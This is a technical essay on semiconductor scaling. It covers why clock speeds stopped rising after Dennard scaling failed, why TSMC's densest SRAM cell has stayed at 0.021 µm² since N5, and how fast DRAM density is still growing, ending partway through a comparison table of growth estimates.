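Clock speeds stopped rising over about two generations, but the conditions for this had been developing for much longer. Manufacturers never followed Dennard's recipe strictly. For most of the 1980s and early 1990s, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with old ones, while transistors shrank from 2 micrometres to about half a micrometre.

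The voltage then began to fall, but accounts differ on how fast. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as roughly proportional to transistor size, as the recipe requires. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, including Horowitz, found in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, that it fell only with the square root of that size. The slower rate is more likely, because the larger dataset supports it and because Dennard and colleagues found the same relation in their own records. They think designers deliberately lowered the voltages gradually to keep performance growing smoothly without a rapid increase in leakage.

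Clock speeds rose faster than Dennard's scaling rules allowed. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if they had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors would have been running at around 500 MHz in 2012. Designers got the rest mainly from pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into shorter stages, like an assembly line, so that the clock can run faster. The Intel 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and the last main version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Horowitz and colleagues put the combined effect at a doubling of clock speed per generation, whereas better transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4.

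All of this produced heat. Between the 80386 and the Pentium 4, dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. By the formula for switching power, power density should have risen 200-fold (16 × 200/4²). Danowitz and colleagues found that it rose a little over 32-fold by 2005, because designers had learned to save energy, for instance by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. These savings had grown for years but then levelled off too.

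Dennard scaling's central prediction, constant power density, had thus been failing for about two decades before 2004. Voltage reductions slowed one or two nodes before clock speeds stopped rising, and between those nodes the clock speed of the Pentium 4 more than doubled. Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation of clock speeds from 2000, which seems too early for Intel but may better fit the many other manufacturers in their data. Veedrac is right that clock speed growth ended abruptly, but the physical rule broke down gradually.

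### A hypothesis about hidden reserves

Heat built up gradually but halted the rise in clock speeds abruptly, possibly because rising speeds were using up a reserve, the amount of power a chip could tolerate, which did not appear on a graph of clock speed. None of the engineers cited above puts it this way, but their history suggests the hypothesis that a trend ends abruptly when it uses up a hidden reserve, and gradually when each step requires visibly more resources than the last.

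An exponential trend covers most of the distance to a limit in its last few doublings. Power density rose 32-fold over 20 years, which is a doubling every four years. If ordinary cooling could handle no more than the 2005 level, chips were at a quarter of the limit in 1997 and half in 2001. During that time a bigger fan was enough, and customers had little reason to choose a slower processor. Then all fast desktop chips reached the limit within a few years, because they relied on much the same cooling.

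If each increase in speed had instead required a much more expensive cooling system from the beginning, the customers who needed speed least would have stopped paying for it first. Others would have followed, and average clock speeds would have levelled off over many generations.

"Hidden" here means hidden from someone who extrapolates the trend alone. Engineers could see the reserve shrinking, and in 2001 Intel named rising power among the challenges of designing the Pentium 4. A forecaster who had plotted watts per square millimetre beside clock speed would have had several years' warning. The hypothesis suggests looking for a resource that a trend is using up but that does not yet limit it. It also suggests that any further growth will come from improvements that don't use the reserve, as happened with processor performance.

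One case can only suggest such a rule. A trend that stopped abruptly after several generations of steeply rising costs would be evidence against it, as would one that faded slowly while drawing on a cheap reserve.

Finding the reserve would still not have shown when the trend would end, because engineers can sometimes refill it. In the early 1980s the leading chips used nMOS circuits, and Horowitz and colleagues recount how their power rose from about one watt to more than ten. The industry then moved to CMOS, a design that draws significant current only while it is switching. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one, which allowed the industry to keep the supply at 5 volts for four generations. A forecaster who had spotted the power problem in 1980 and predicted the end of rising clock speeds would have been wrong by more than 20 years. The industry could switch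 to CMOS when it needed to because the technology had existed since 1963, but in 2004 no comparable replacement was available.

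## SRAM: why the cell stopped shrinking and how sudden it was

Veedrac underestimated the trouble SRAM scaling was in when writing in 2021, and it now looks like the best example of a sudden stop. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.074 square micrometres (µm²) in 2015 to 0.021 in 2020, and it is still 0.021 on N2, which went into production in late 2025. The transistors used for computation kept getting denser in the meantime, so the cause has to be specific to the memory cell.

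### Why reading and writing conflict

An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter has a pull-up transistor, which connects the output to the supply voltage, and a pull-down transistor, which connects it to ground. The output of each inverter is the input of the other, so one output stays high and the other stays low. Two access transistors connect these outputs to two wires called bitlines, which all the cells in a column share.

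To read the cell, the surrounding circuits charge both bitlines to the supply voltage and switch on the access transistors. On the side with the low output, current flows from the bitline through the access transistor and the pull-down transistor to ground. The bitline's voltage drops slightly, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects the drop. But the current also raises the voltage of the low output, which lies between the two transistors. If they were simple resistors, that voltage would be

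V = V_dd × R_down/(R_down + R_access),

where V_dd is the supply voltage. With equal resistances, the output rises to half the supply voltage, which is roughly where the other inverter switches, so reading the bit could flip it. With half the resistance in the pull-down transistor, the output rises only to a third. Real cells are somewhat safer than this because an access transistor weakens as the voltage behind it rises, but a stable read still requires an access transistor that is weak compared with the pull-down.

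To write to the cell, the surrounding circuits connect one bitline to ground, and the access transistor must pull down an output that the pull-up transistor is holding high. This is easy only if the access transistor is strong. However, making the access transistor weaker relative to the pull-down transistor makes reads safer and writes harder, according to Intel's Xiaofei Wang, quoted in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025).

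A working cell therefore needs pull-downs stronger than the access transistors, and access transistors stronger than the pull-ups, each by a large enough margin to survive imperfect manufacturing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of the design company Synopsys calls this conflict an inherent flaw of the cell and says random variation takes up more of the margin as cells get smaller.

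### Pelgrom's relation

Pelgrom's relation, named after the Dutch engineer Marcel Pelgrom, gives the size of that variation. For two neighbouring transistors of the same design, the difference between their threshold voltages has a standard deviation of

σ = A/√(W × L),

where W and L are the width and length of the channel and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. The square root comes from averaging. A threshold depends on many small random details, such as how many impurity atoms happen to lie under the gate. If the average number is N, the actual number typically differs from it by √N, a relative error of 1/√N, and N is proportional to the channel's area. Halving the area therefore raises σ by 41%.

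This matters because chips have so many cells. TSMC's standard test chip has 256 megabits, or about 268 million cells. Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 25 millivolts (mV) and that a cell fails if the mismatch exceeds 150 mV in the wrong direction. The limit is then six standard deviations away, so about one cell in a billion fails, an average of 0.26 per chip. Roughly three chips in four have no bad cells. If the designer halves the area of every transistor, σ rises to 35 mV and the limit is only 4.2 standard deviations away. One cell in 90,000 then fails, or about 3,000 per chip.

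Error correction could repair almost all of the 3,000 bad cells. A common code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct one error in each group. If the bad cells are scattered, only about one group per chip would contain two. The code requires 12.5% more cells, and groups that already contain a bad cell lose their protection against errors from stray radiation. But if the designer halves the size of the transistors again, the chip has more than 360,000 bad cells and about 19,000 groups that the code can't correct. Under these assumptions, error correction allows one large step and then fails, so it would not restore an exponential trend.

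Logic circuits tolerate transistor variation better than SRAM cells do. A signal usually passes through many logic gates in a row, so their deviations partly cancel, and a weak transistor often only delays the result. An SRAM cell doesn't benefit from this averaging because its own six transistors have to work together.

A thinner gate insulator reduces the variation by lowering A, and a higher supply voltage leaves more margin to tolerate it. Both have run into the limits that ended Dennard scaling. Jongsin Yun of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering that insulator thickness and supply voltage have barely fallen in recent nodes, and raising the voltage would produce more heat. Engineers can also enlarge the channel without enlarging the cell by building the channel upwards, so Pelgrom's relation alone does not set a minimum cell size.

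### Fins, contacts and wires

The industry built upwards. From N16 to N3, TSMC used FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped over it. A designer can strengthen a FinFET only by adding whole fins. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), one kind of cell has two fins in each of four transistors and one in each of the other two. Yun explains that the smallest cells have one fin in each of the six.

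When the access transistor and the pull-up have one fin each, they are the same size, which makes the cell hard to write at low voltages. Designers compensate with write-assist circuits, which briefly push the bitline below ground or lower the cell's supply voltage. These circuits sit outside the cell, so shrinking the cell adds circuitry elsewhere in the memory block. Designers also cannot remove another fin, because each of these transistors has only one.

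N2 and Intel's comparable node, 18A, replaced fins with a stack of flat silicon sheets surrounded by the gate, a design known as gate-all-around. Designers can choose the width of the sheets, whereas they could only use a whole number of fins. Wang says this let Intel give the access and pull-down transistors different widths and avoid one of the usual circuits for protecting reads.

TSMC's cell still kept the same area, so the need for a whole number of fins can't have been the only obstacle. Geert Hellings of the Belgian research institute imec had expected difficulty, telling Semiconductor Engineering that a fin is about 5 nanometres wide and a sheet about 15. Four sit side by side in a cell, so replacing fins with sheets would make it 40 nanometres taller unless engineers saved the space elsewhere. TSMC may have needed whatever savings it found just to keep the cell from growing.

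The connections also take up room. In Semiconductor Engineering, Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence, which sells chip-design software, attributes the slowdown to the extremely narrow transistors, gate contacts and lowest layers of wiring. He says manufacturing tools and the need for good yields prevent them from shrinking much further. Narrower wires have more resistance, which slows the cells at the far end of a bitline. Yun says the latest designs merge two or three metal tracks into one bitline to reduce this resistance.

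Logic also needs contacts and wires, but it had more room to shrink. Cheng Wang of Flex Logix, a chip-design company, says that SRAM has traditionally used smaller dimensions than logic. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* explains that on N5, TSMC reduced the gaps between neighbouring logic cells and placed gate contacts directly above the transistors. Such changes help most where a layout still has unused space, and SRAM had little left.

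### The record from N16 to N2

The table shows the area of TSMC's densest SRAM cell. The figures up to N5 come from WikiChip's *16 nm*, the archived encyclopedia article *7 nm process* and WikiChip. The figures for the two versions of N3 come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), and the figure for N2 comes from TSMC's research page *Memory*. The last column is the natural logarithm of the gain in cells per unit area, so 0.69 would be a doubling.

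| Node | Volume production | Cell area (µm²) | Ratio to the node before | Growth per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2015 | 0.074 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| N7 | 2018 | 0.027 | 0.36 over two nodes, or 0.60 each | 0.50 |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| N3B | late 2022 | 0.0199 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| N3E | late 2023 | 0.021 | 1.00 (compared with N5) | 0 |
| N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 | 1.00 | 0 |

The slowdown began before N3. At N5, SRAM density rose by 29%, about half the average gain of the two preceding steps (N16 to N10 and N10 to N7), while logic became 1.84 times as dense. Ranganathan recalls SRAM density rising by 50% to 100% with every node from 65 nanometres to 5, but that overstates the gain at N5.

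N16 makes the earlier trend harder to judge. TSMC introduced fins on that node but kept the spacing of gates and wires from its 20-nanometre process, so the cell shrank by only 14%. The next two steps may have been unusually large because they made up for this small one. Average growth over all three steps from 20 nanometres to N7 was 0.39 per node, which puts N5 about a third below that trend.

Some engineers think SRAM scaling faltered much earlier. Semiconductor Engineering says that SRAM was already lagging behind logic at 20 nanometres, and prints a chart by the consultancy Objective Analysis in which the cell's area, divided by the square of the node's nominal size, rises rapidly. This ratio is 289 for the N16 cell and 551 for the N7 cell, although the N7 cell is almost two thirds smaller. Node numbers are names rather than measurements, so the ratio rose partly because manufacturers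 lowered the numbers quickly and partly because SRAM shrank slowly.

N5 was a clearer warning, and people noticed it at the time. Apple's A14, a phone processor made on N5, was only 1.49 times as dense as its predecessor, although TSMC had advertised a factor of 1.8. In *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*, SemiAnalysis blamed the "slow death of SRAM scaling" and expected it to continue on later nodes. TSMC had published the size of the N5 cell well before Veedrac's essay of December 2021, so a forecaster who plotted SRAM separately could have seen that scaling was slowing, though not that it would stop at the next node.

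That became public in December 2022, when TSMC's figures for N3 showed that in N3B, the original version, the cell was 5% smaller than on N5, and in N3E, the slightly relaxed version intended for most products, it was no smaller. WikiChip Fuse compares this with 1.6- to 1.7-fold increases in transistor density.

TSMC also sells faster, larger cells, which have also barely shrunk. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports a comparison of N5 with N2 by the chip designer MediaTek. The area of logic fell by 40%, but a six-transistor cell designed for high current shrank by only 2%. On N3E, that cell was 1% or 2% larger than on N5.

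An eight-transistor cell shrank by 18% over the same period. The two extra transistors in such cells typically handle reading, so a read doesn't disturb the stored bit. The 18% reduction is therefore some evidence that the conflict between reading and writing helped stop the six-transistor cell from shrinking. That conflict can't be the whole cause, because the eight-transistor cell still shrank by less than half as much as logic.

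### Intel's slower approach to the same size

Intel's SRAM cell used to shrink to between 0.5 and 0.6 of its previous area with each node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* gives 0.0312 µm² for Intel 7 and 0.024 µm² for Intel 4, which is 0.77 of the previous area. The shrinking had therefore slowed at Intel too, though it was still continuing when TSMC's had stopped.

Intel reports two SRAM cells for 18A. The high-density cell has an area of 0.021 µm², 0.88 times that of its FinFET predecessor, so 14% more cells fit in the same area. The high-current cell has an area of 0.023 µm², 0.77 times that of its predecessor, so 30% more fit. Intel's widely quoted claim of a 30% improvement therefore apparently refers to the high-current cell. *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D* (Patel, Koch and Wong, 2025) attributes the larger gain to replacing two fins with one stack of wide sheets,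 and describes it as a one-time benefit.

Intel thus reached 0.021 µm² five years after TSMC and by a different route. The two companies' cells match in size even though their logic differs greatly in density. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2's densest logic and 238 million for 18A's. If SRAM depended on the same dimensions as logic, TSMC's cell should be considerably smaller than Intel's. But both companies buy their most advanced lithography machines from the same supplier, so a limit they share is not necessarily a law of nature.

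### The N2 cell that did not shrink

For a few months, N2 seemed to have ended the standstill. Shortly before TSMC presented the node at a conference in December 2024, *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the cell would shrink to around 0.0175 µm² and that macro density, which includes the surrounding circuits, would reach 38 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²). In mid-2025, *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (Bits&Chips) still compared that cell size with the 0.021 µm² of Intel's 18A, but warned that such numbers depend on what each process is meant for.

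TSMC's 2025 paper confirms the density, at 38.1 Mb/mm², but gives the cell's area as 0.021 µm². The manufacturer's figure should be the correct one. Someone may have calculated the smaller figure from the density. Tom's Hardware lists 31.8 Mb/mm² for N3E and 38 Mb/mm² for N2. If the whole improvement had come from the cell, its area would have fallen to 0.0176 µm² (0.021 × 31.8/38).

The improvement must instead have come from the rest of the memory block. A square millimetre filled entirely with 0.021 µm² cells would hold 47.6 million of them, so a density of 38.1 Mb/mm² means cells cover 80% of the block. TSMC puts the density gain over the previous node at a factor of 1.1, so cells covered about 73% of the block before.

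Even if TSMC could remove every circuit around the cells, density would rise by at most a factor of 1.25. The limit may be lower. LaPedus reports that TSMC's block has 4,096 × 145 cells and a capacity of 580 kilobits. These figures agree only if a kilobit is 1,024 bits. If TSMC's megabit is likewise 1,048,576 bits, cells already cover 84% of the block, and density could rise by at most a factor of 1.19.

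TSMC gained the space mainly by attaching more cells to each bitline. Cells that aren't being read leak a little current into the bitline, and the current from the cell being read has to be distinguishable from their combined leakage. This limits how many cells a bitline can have. FinFETs allowed 256. N2's transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so TSMC could attach 512, and each amplifier can serve twice as many cells. Longer bitlines have more resistance and capacitance, so the engineers moved some of the circuits that help with writing to the far end.

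This density didn't require new transistors. IEEE Spectrum reports that Synopsys reached the same 38.1 Mb/mm² with FinFETs, though at less than half the speed. Density has hardly changed since then. *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* describes another of Intel's memory blocks, and the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists a 2-nanometre TSMC design with 37.4 Mb/mm². Those designs may have been optimised for something other than density, such as energy use.

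### What happens to a whole chip

WikiChip Fuse illustrates the consequences with an imaginary chip of ten billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM and the rest in logic. On N16 the chip would measure 255 square millimetres, with SRAM covering 17.6% of it. On N5 it would measure 56 square millimetres, with SRAM covering 22.5%. On N3 it would shrink to 44 square millimetres, but the SRAM would still occupy 12.58 square millimetres, the same as on N5, so its share would rise to nearly 30%.

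Between N16 and N5, the chip shrank by an average factor of 1.66 per node. From N5 to N3 it shrank by a factor of only 1.27, although the logic was still getting denser. If logic density rose by another factor of 1.6 after that and the SRAM stayed the same, the whole chip would shrink by a factor of 1.37. However small the logic gets, the chip can't be smaller than its SRAM.

The example probably understates the problem. Four billion transistors make 667 million six-transistor cells, which at 0.021 µm² each take up 14 square millimetres rather than 12.58. The calculation also seems to leave out the surrounding circuits. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* assumes that these take up about 30% of a memory block on N5, which would raise the SRAM total to 20 square millimetres, or about 39% of the N3 chip.

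### A halt, a drop in pace or a gradual slowdown

TSMC's cell area barely meets the definition of a halt. Its growth fell to zero over two generations, from 0.50 per node at N7 to 0.25 at N5 and zero at N3E. With one more intermediate step, it would have counted as a gradual slowdown.

A slower but lasting rate of shrinking looks unlikely. If cell density had continued to double every decade, which is Veedrac's rough estimate for DRAM, the N2 cell would measure about 0.014 µm². Instead, the cell measured 0.021 µm² at both nodes after N5. The earlier detection calculation required three nodes after N5, but it allowed for 16% scatter around the trend, and the areas at these two nodes are the same.

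Growth in macro density is better described as having slowed. TSMC's figures show a 10% gain at N2, compared with WikiChip's estimate of 30% for N5. But this growth depends on the surrounding circuits, which are running out of room to shrink. At 10% per node, it could continue for little more than two nodes before cells filled the entire block. Extrapolating the current growth rate would repeat the mistake of extrapolating cell area from N7.

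Intel's record looks more like a gradual slowdown, with the cell shrinking by 40% to 50% per node, then by 23%, then by 12%. Much of that is because Intel started from a larger cell. The smallest cell that any manufacturer can produce in volume is a more useful measure for forecasters, and among these companies it has shrunk by at most 5% since 2020.

### Whether the cell will shrink again

Ahmad and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that SRAM scaling "is dead". Semiconductor Engineering considers SRAM unlikely to scale as fast as it once did. In the same article, Rahul Thukral of Synopsys agrees that N2's gains came largely from the logic surrounding the cell, but he expects the cell itself to shrink on later gate-all-around nodes as designers become able to vary the width of each transistor more freely.

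Thukral's company sells memory designs, so it has some interest in the outcome, and similar hopes have failed before. In 2022 WikiChip Fuse said the historical rate of shrinking had ended but still expected TSMC to release a denser cell for N3. TSMC's high-density cell was still 0.021 µm² at N2. But N2 is TSMC's first gate-all-around node, so engineers have had little time to exploit the adjustable widths.

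TSMC's published plans don't show whether it expects SRAM to become denser. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* reports that A14, due in 2028, will be 1.2 times as dense as N2 for a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If those are shares of area, logic alone could produce the gain by becoming 1.5 times as dense. If SRAM also became 1.2 times as dense, logic would need to become only 1.3 times as dense.

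Engineers have also proposed ways to pack the transistors closer together. The forksheet design does this by putting an insulating wall between the two types of transistor in a cell, n-type and p-type. In 2021 imec presented an SRAM density of about 60 mebibits per square millimetre for a hypothetical forksheet node, roughly twice the density of products at the time. But Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that no manufacturer had announced a node with forksheets.

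Stacked transistors, or CFETs, offer a larger change by placing the p-type transistors above the n-type ones. The usual SRAM cell has four strips of silicon side by side, two of each type, so stacking could at best leave two side by side and halve the cell's area to about 0.0105 µm². A halving would equal 1.4 nodes of progress at the pace of N16 to N7. Another such gain would require more layers or a different improvement.

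Progress on stacked transistors (CFETs) has been quick in the laboratory. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) announced what it called the world's smallest six-transistor SRAM cell, from TSMC, and a working CFET test circuit. In 2026 Samsung built stacked transistors with gates 42 nanometres apart, compared with 51 on N5. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), which is publicity for the conference, suggested that transistors with this spacing could be manufactured at industrial scale.

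In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected volume production of CFETs to be about ten years away, because the devices are still expensive and many come out faulty. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) likewise notes that research roadmaps place several generations of gate-all-around transistors before CFETs. If both are right and the later gate-all-around nodes bring no improvement, the standstill will last from 2020 until the mid-2030s.

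MediaTek has instead made the cell more complicated. The six-transistor cell has four n-type transistors and two p-type ones, an imbalance that requires special layout rules. MediaTek's cell has ten transistors, and two cells together form a block with equal numbers of each type, which better suits the ordinary layout of logic. MediaTek's cell is 22% to 63% denser than TSMC's standard eight-transistor cell. If such cells shrink along with logic, they may eventually compete with the six-transistor cell too.

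TSMC has also experimented with placing DRAM among a processor's wiring layers. Its test memory reached 63.7 Mb/mm², about 1.7 times the density of N2's SRAM, but Patel and colleagues consider the work early-stage. Even a successful replacement for SRAM would not make the SRAM cell smaller, just as processors improved after 2004 without clock speeds rising again.

### How much of the cause is physical

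Random variation in transistors is largely a physical limit, because even with better tools or more money, a factory couldn't place every atom where the designer wants it. The voltage floor from Dennard scaling is also physical. Because of these two limits, a designer can't make a six-transistor cell much smaller just by accepting weaker transistors.

TSMC manufactured a 0.0199 µm² cell on N3B, so these constraints did not fix the limit at 0.021 µm². It returned to the larger cell on N3E, presumably because an easier manufacturing process was worth more than a 5% smaller cell. The contacts and the lowest wires seem to have been limits of precision, as Ranganathan's account suggests. The need for a whole number of fins was a limit of one transistor design, and the industry removed it at great expense without making TSMC's cell smaller.

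The physical explanation accounts best for why SRAM stopped keeping up with logic. Both have to use the same silicon and nearly the same voltage, but only SRAM needs millions of tiny circuits to each work on their own. The hidden-reserve hypothesis partly fits, because write-assist circuits and unused voltage margin let the cell keep shrinking for a time, and neither appears on a graph of cell area. The node at which the cell stopped shrinking depended more on yield and cost, so someone who had correctly identified the physics in 2018 could still have predicted the wrong node.

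## DRAM: why it slowed and by how much

Unlike TSMC's SRAM cell, the DRAM cell is still shrinking, and each new node fits more bits into a square millimetre. Yet estimates of recent progress range from none to eightfold a decade, largely because some measure density and others measure cost. Cost per bit no longer falls as fast as density rises because denser DRAM is increasingly hard to make, and the difficulty begins with how a cell is read.

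### Reading a cell

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor. Robert Dennard invented this design at IBM in 1967, according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024). Intel's DRAM of 1973 still used three transistors per cell, because the charge on a single small capacitor was too weak to read. The one-transistor cell had taken over by 1977, after the chip company Mostek combined it with a sense amplifier, a circuit that detects very small voltage differences.

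The cells form a grid. A wire called a wordline switches on the transistors in one row, and each transistor connects its capacitor to its column's bitline. The bitline is long, so it stores charge too, and it has more capacitance than the cell.

Before a read, the chip sets the bitline to half the supply voltage, V_dd. A full capacitor then raises that voltage slightly and an empty one lowers it. Because the total charge stays the same, the change is

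ΔV = (V_cell − V_dd/2) × C_cell/(C_cell + C_bit),

where V_cell is the voltage on the capacitor, C_cell its capacitance and C_bit the capacitance of the bitline. Patel and colleagues give 6 to 7 femtofarads (fF) for the capacitor and more than 30 fF for the bitline. With 6.5 fF, 30 fF and the 1.1 volts of DDR5, the current standard for main memory, the signal is 0.55 × 6.5/36.5, or about 0.1 volts.

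That is the signal from a freshly written cell, which holds about 40,000 electrons. The charge leaks away, so the chip must read and rewrite every cell about every 32 milliseconds. If a full capacitor loses a fifth of its voltage in that time, the signal falls by two fifths, to 59 millivolts (mV), because the signal comes only from the voltage above half the supply voltage. The transistor therefore has to leak extremely little when it is off, which makes it harder to shrink than a transistor in a processor.

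Halving the cell's capacitance would cut the fresh signal from 98 mV to 54 mV. A designer could restore the signal by making the bitlines half as long, but the chip would then need twice as many sense amplifiers, which would take up some of the space saved. This is why the capacitance can't fall much as the cell shrinks.

### Why denser capacitors have to be taller

To save space, manufacturers build the capacitor as a tall, narrow cylinder. If the cylinder has diameter D and height h, and an insulating layer of thickness t covers its wall, the capacitance is roughly

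C = ε × πDh/t,

where ε measures how well the insulator stores electrical energy. With the same insulator and the same capacitance, the product of D and h can't change, so the height has to grow as 1/D.

The number of capacitors that fit on a chip is proportional to 1/D², provided the gaps between them shrink as well. The aspect ratio, h/D, is also proportional to 1/D², so doubling the density doubles the aspect ratio.

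A capacitor 1,000 nanometres tall and 20 nanometres wide has an aspect ratio of 50. Doubling the density makes it 1,414 nanometres tall and 14 nanometres wide, an aspect ratio of 100. Doubling it again makes the capacitor 2,000 nanometres tall and 10 nanometres wide. Increasing density 100-fold in a decade would have required a capacitor 10,000 nanometres tall and 2 nanometres wide, which is impossible because the layers inside it are a few nanometres thick.

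A commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* similarly argued in 2021 that the insulator's properties set a minimum diameter. That limit is real, but the difficulties start well before it, and Patel and colleagues describe how they build up. Etching a deeper hole requires a thicker protective mask, which requires a thicker layer of light-sensitive material, which is harder to pattern. The hole must stay straight all the way down and meet the transistor below without touching its neighbours. The factory then has to coat the walls with several defect-free layers.

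In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is DRAM's Future*, the analyst Jim Handy says that insulators with a much higher ε could extend DRAM scaling, although they are harder to work with. By the formula above, doubling ε would let density double once at the same aspect ratio. The next doubling would need another new material or a taller capacitor.

### The amplifier shrinks too

Sense amplifiers sit at the ends of the bitlines, so they have to get smaller as the bitlines get closer together. An amplifier compares the bitline in use with an idle neighbour that started at nearly the same voltage. It then drives the difference to a full high or low value, which also restores the charge that the read removed.

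The amplifier relies on matched transistors, so Pelgrom's relation applies to it much as it does to an SRAM cell. If the mismatch has a standard deviation of 10 mV, the 59 mV signal from the leaky cell above leaves a margin of 5.9 standard deviations. Halving the transistors' area cuts the margin to 4.2, and failures multiply as they do in SRAM. Patel and colleagues say the amplifiers are now at least as difficult as the cells.

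However, DRAM designers have more freedom than SRAM designers. Because many cells share one amplifier, designers can make each amplifier larger and still keep the chip dense. They can also shorten the bitlines, as described above, or add spare columns to replace faulty ones. Each of these measures takes up area, which offsets some of the benefit of a smaller cell.

### A rising cost instead of a wall

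Manufacturers can still increase density another step by spending more on etching and deposition. But more spending could not restore the old pace for long, because each doubling of density requires another doubling of the aspect ratio. This relation is a physical reason why 100-fold growth per decade had to end, though cost and manufacturing precision largely determine how much growth is left.

The literature often blurs the distinction between physical and economic limits. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurrahman et al., 2025), from Stanford and Microsoft, says that DRAM has hit fundamental physical limits. But it also says that smaller cells are technically feasible and that manufacturing difficulties stop them from being cheaper. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu et al., 2025) says more directly that newer nodes reduce the size of a cell but not its cost.

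A denser node doesn't lower the cost per bit if the cost of a wafer rises as much as the number of bits on it, or if too many chips fail. Ahmad and colleagues report that only about half the chips on Samsung's newest DRAM node, called 1c, worked in 2025. At that yield, a node with a third more bits per wafer produces fewer working bits than an older node with a yield above two thirds. Samsung's yield has since improved, so some of that extra cost was temporary.

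### Measuring the slowdown in density

In *The Memory Wall*, Patel and colleagues write that DRAM density used to double every 18 months, or grow 100-fold a decade, but only doubled in the decade before 2024. These figures imply that the growth rate fell from 0.46 to 0.07 a year. Veedrac's retrospective also gives about twofold a decade, without specifying the measure. It refers readers to Patel and colleagues for details, so the two estimates may not be independent. Veedrac's 2021 essay described stagnation based on prices and capacities, so the retrospective's change to slow growth may partly reflect a different measure.

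The 100-fold figure has a similar problem. Patel and colleagues describe the 18-month doubling as growth in density in one passage and growth in capacity per chip in another. The two differ because chips were also getting larger.

The difference may be large. Adrian says that before 1998 the size of a DRAM node halved about every six years. That alone would have quadrupled density every six years, which is a growth rate of 0.23 a year, or tenfold a decade. If capacity was growing 100-fold a decade, shrinking accounted for only half of its growth rate, and the rest must have come from more compact cell layouts and bigger chips. Comparing the old growth in capacity with the recent growth in density therefore makes the slowdown look larger than it was.

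Adrian's factor of 1.23 a year for conference prototypes, a growth rate of 0.21, would mean that density growth has hardly slowed. But the article is second-hand and describes charts from an "original article" that it doesn't name. The trend is consistent with the node sizes the article gives, which fell from 29 nanometres around 2014 to 12 by 2023, halving about every seven years. This is a weak check, because node sizes below 20 nanometres are largely names rather than measurements.

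Independent measurements support the claim that cells kept shrinking. Choe found in *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* that the spacing between cells fell with every generation at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's DRAM.

Recent chips provide a better test. DRAM makers name their nodes, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron uses Greek letters for the last three. Ahmad and colleagues give densities for GDDR7, the memory used on gaming graphics cards, in gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²).

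| Node | Manufacturer | Conference year | GDDR7 density (Gb/mm²) | Average gain per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | Samsung | 2024 | 0.192 | |
| 1b | Samsung | 2025 | 0.309 | 27% over two nodes |
| 1c | SK Hynix | 2026 | 0.412 | 33% over one node |

Density therefore rose 2.15-fold over three nodes, an average of 29% per node. Semiconductor Engineering puts the interval between nodes at one and a half to two years, which gives a growth rate of 0.13 to 0.17 a year, or about 3.6-fold to 5.5-fold a decade. Leaving out SK Hynix lowers the decade figure only slightly, to 3.3-fold to 4.9-fold. The density of LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones, rose by a similar 31% from 1a to 1b. If density were only doubling each decade, each node would add 11% to 15%.

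Using conference dates produces a very different result. Density more than doubled between the 2024 and 2026 conferences, which looks like 0.38 a year, close to the pace of the boom years. But Samsung presented its 1z chip several years after introducing that node. The same problem could affect Adrian's graph, which plots prototypes from different manufacturers by presentation date. A prototype might also be presented before its node is ready for sale.

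Comparing different kinds of DRAM causes another error. Samsung's first LPDDR6 chip has a density of 0.360 Gb/mm², about a fifth less than LPDDR5X on the 1b node, although Ahmad and colleagues think Samsung made it on the same node. Its extra control circuits take up only about 5% of the chip, so the researchers suspect the design has other problems. GDDR7 is also only about 70% as dense as LPDDR5X, because its fast circuits take up more room. A graph that mixes these products can show changes in density even when the memory cell stays the same.

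### A gradual slowdown, probably

The next table puts the accounts on one scale. For costs, the growth rate is the rate at which the cost falls.

| Account | Measure | Period | Growth rate a year | Improvement per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | Cost per bit | 37 years of earlier data | 0.45 | 90-fold |
| Patel and colleagues | Density, or capacity per chip | Before the slowdown | 0.46 | 100-fold |
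| Adrian | Density of prototypes | 1999–2023 | 0.21 | 8-fold |
| Calculated from Ahmad and colleagues | Density of GDDR7 | 1z to 1c | 0.13–0.17 | 3.6- to 5.5-fold |
| Patel and colleagues | Density | Decade to 2024 | 0.07 | 2-fold |
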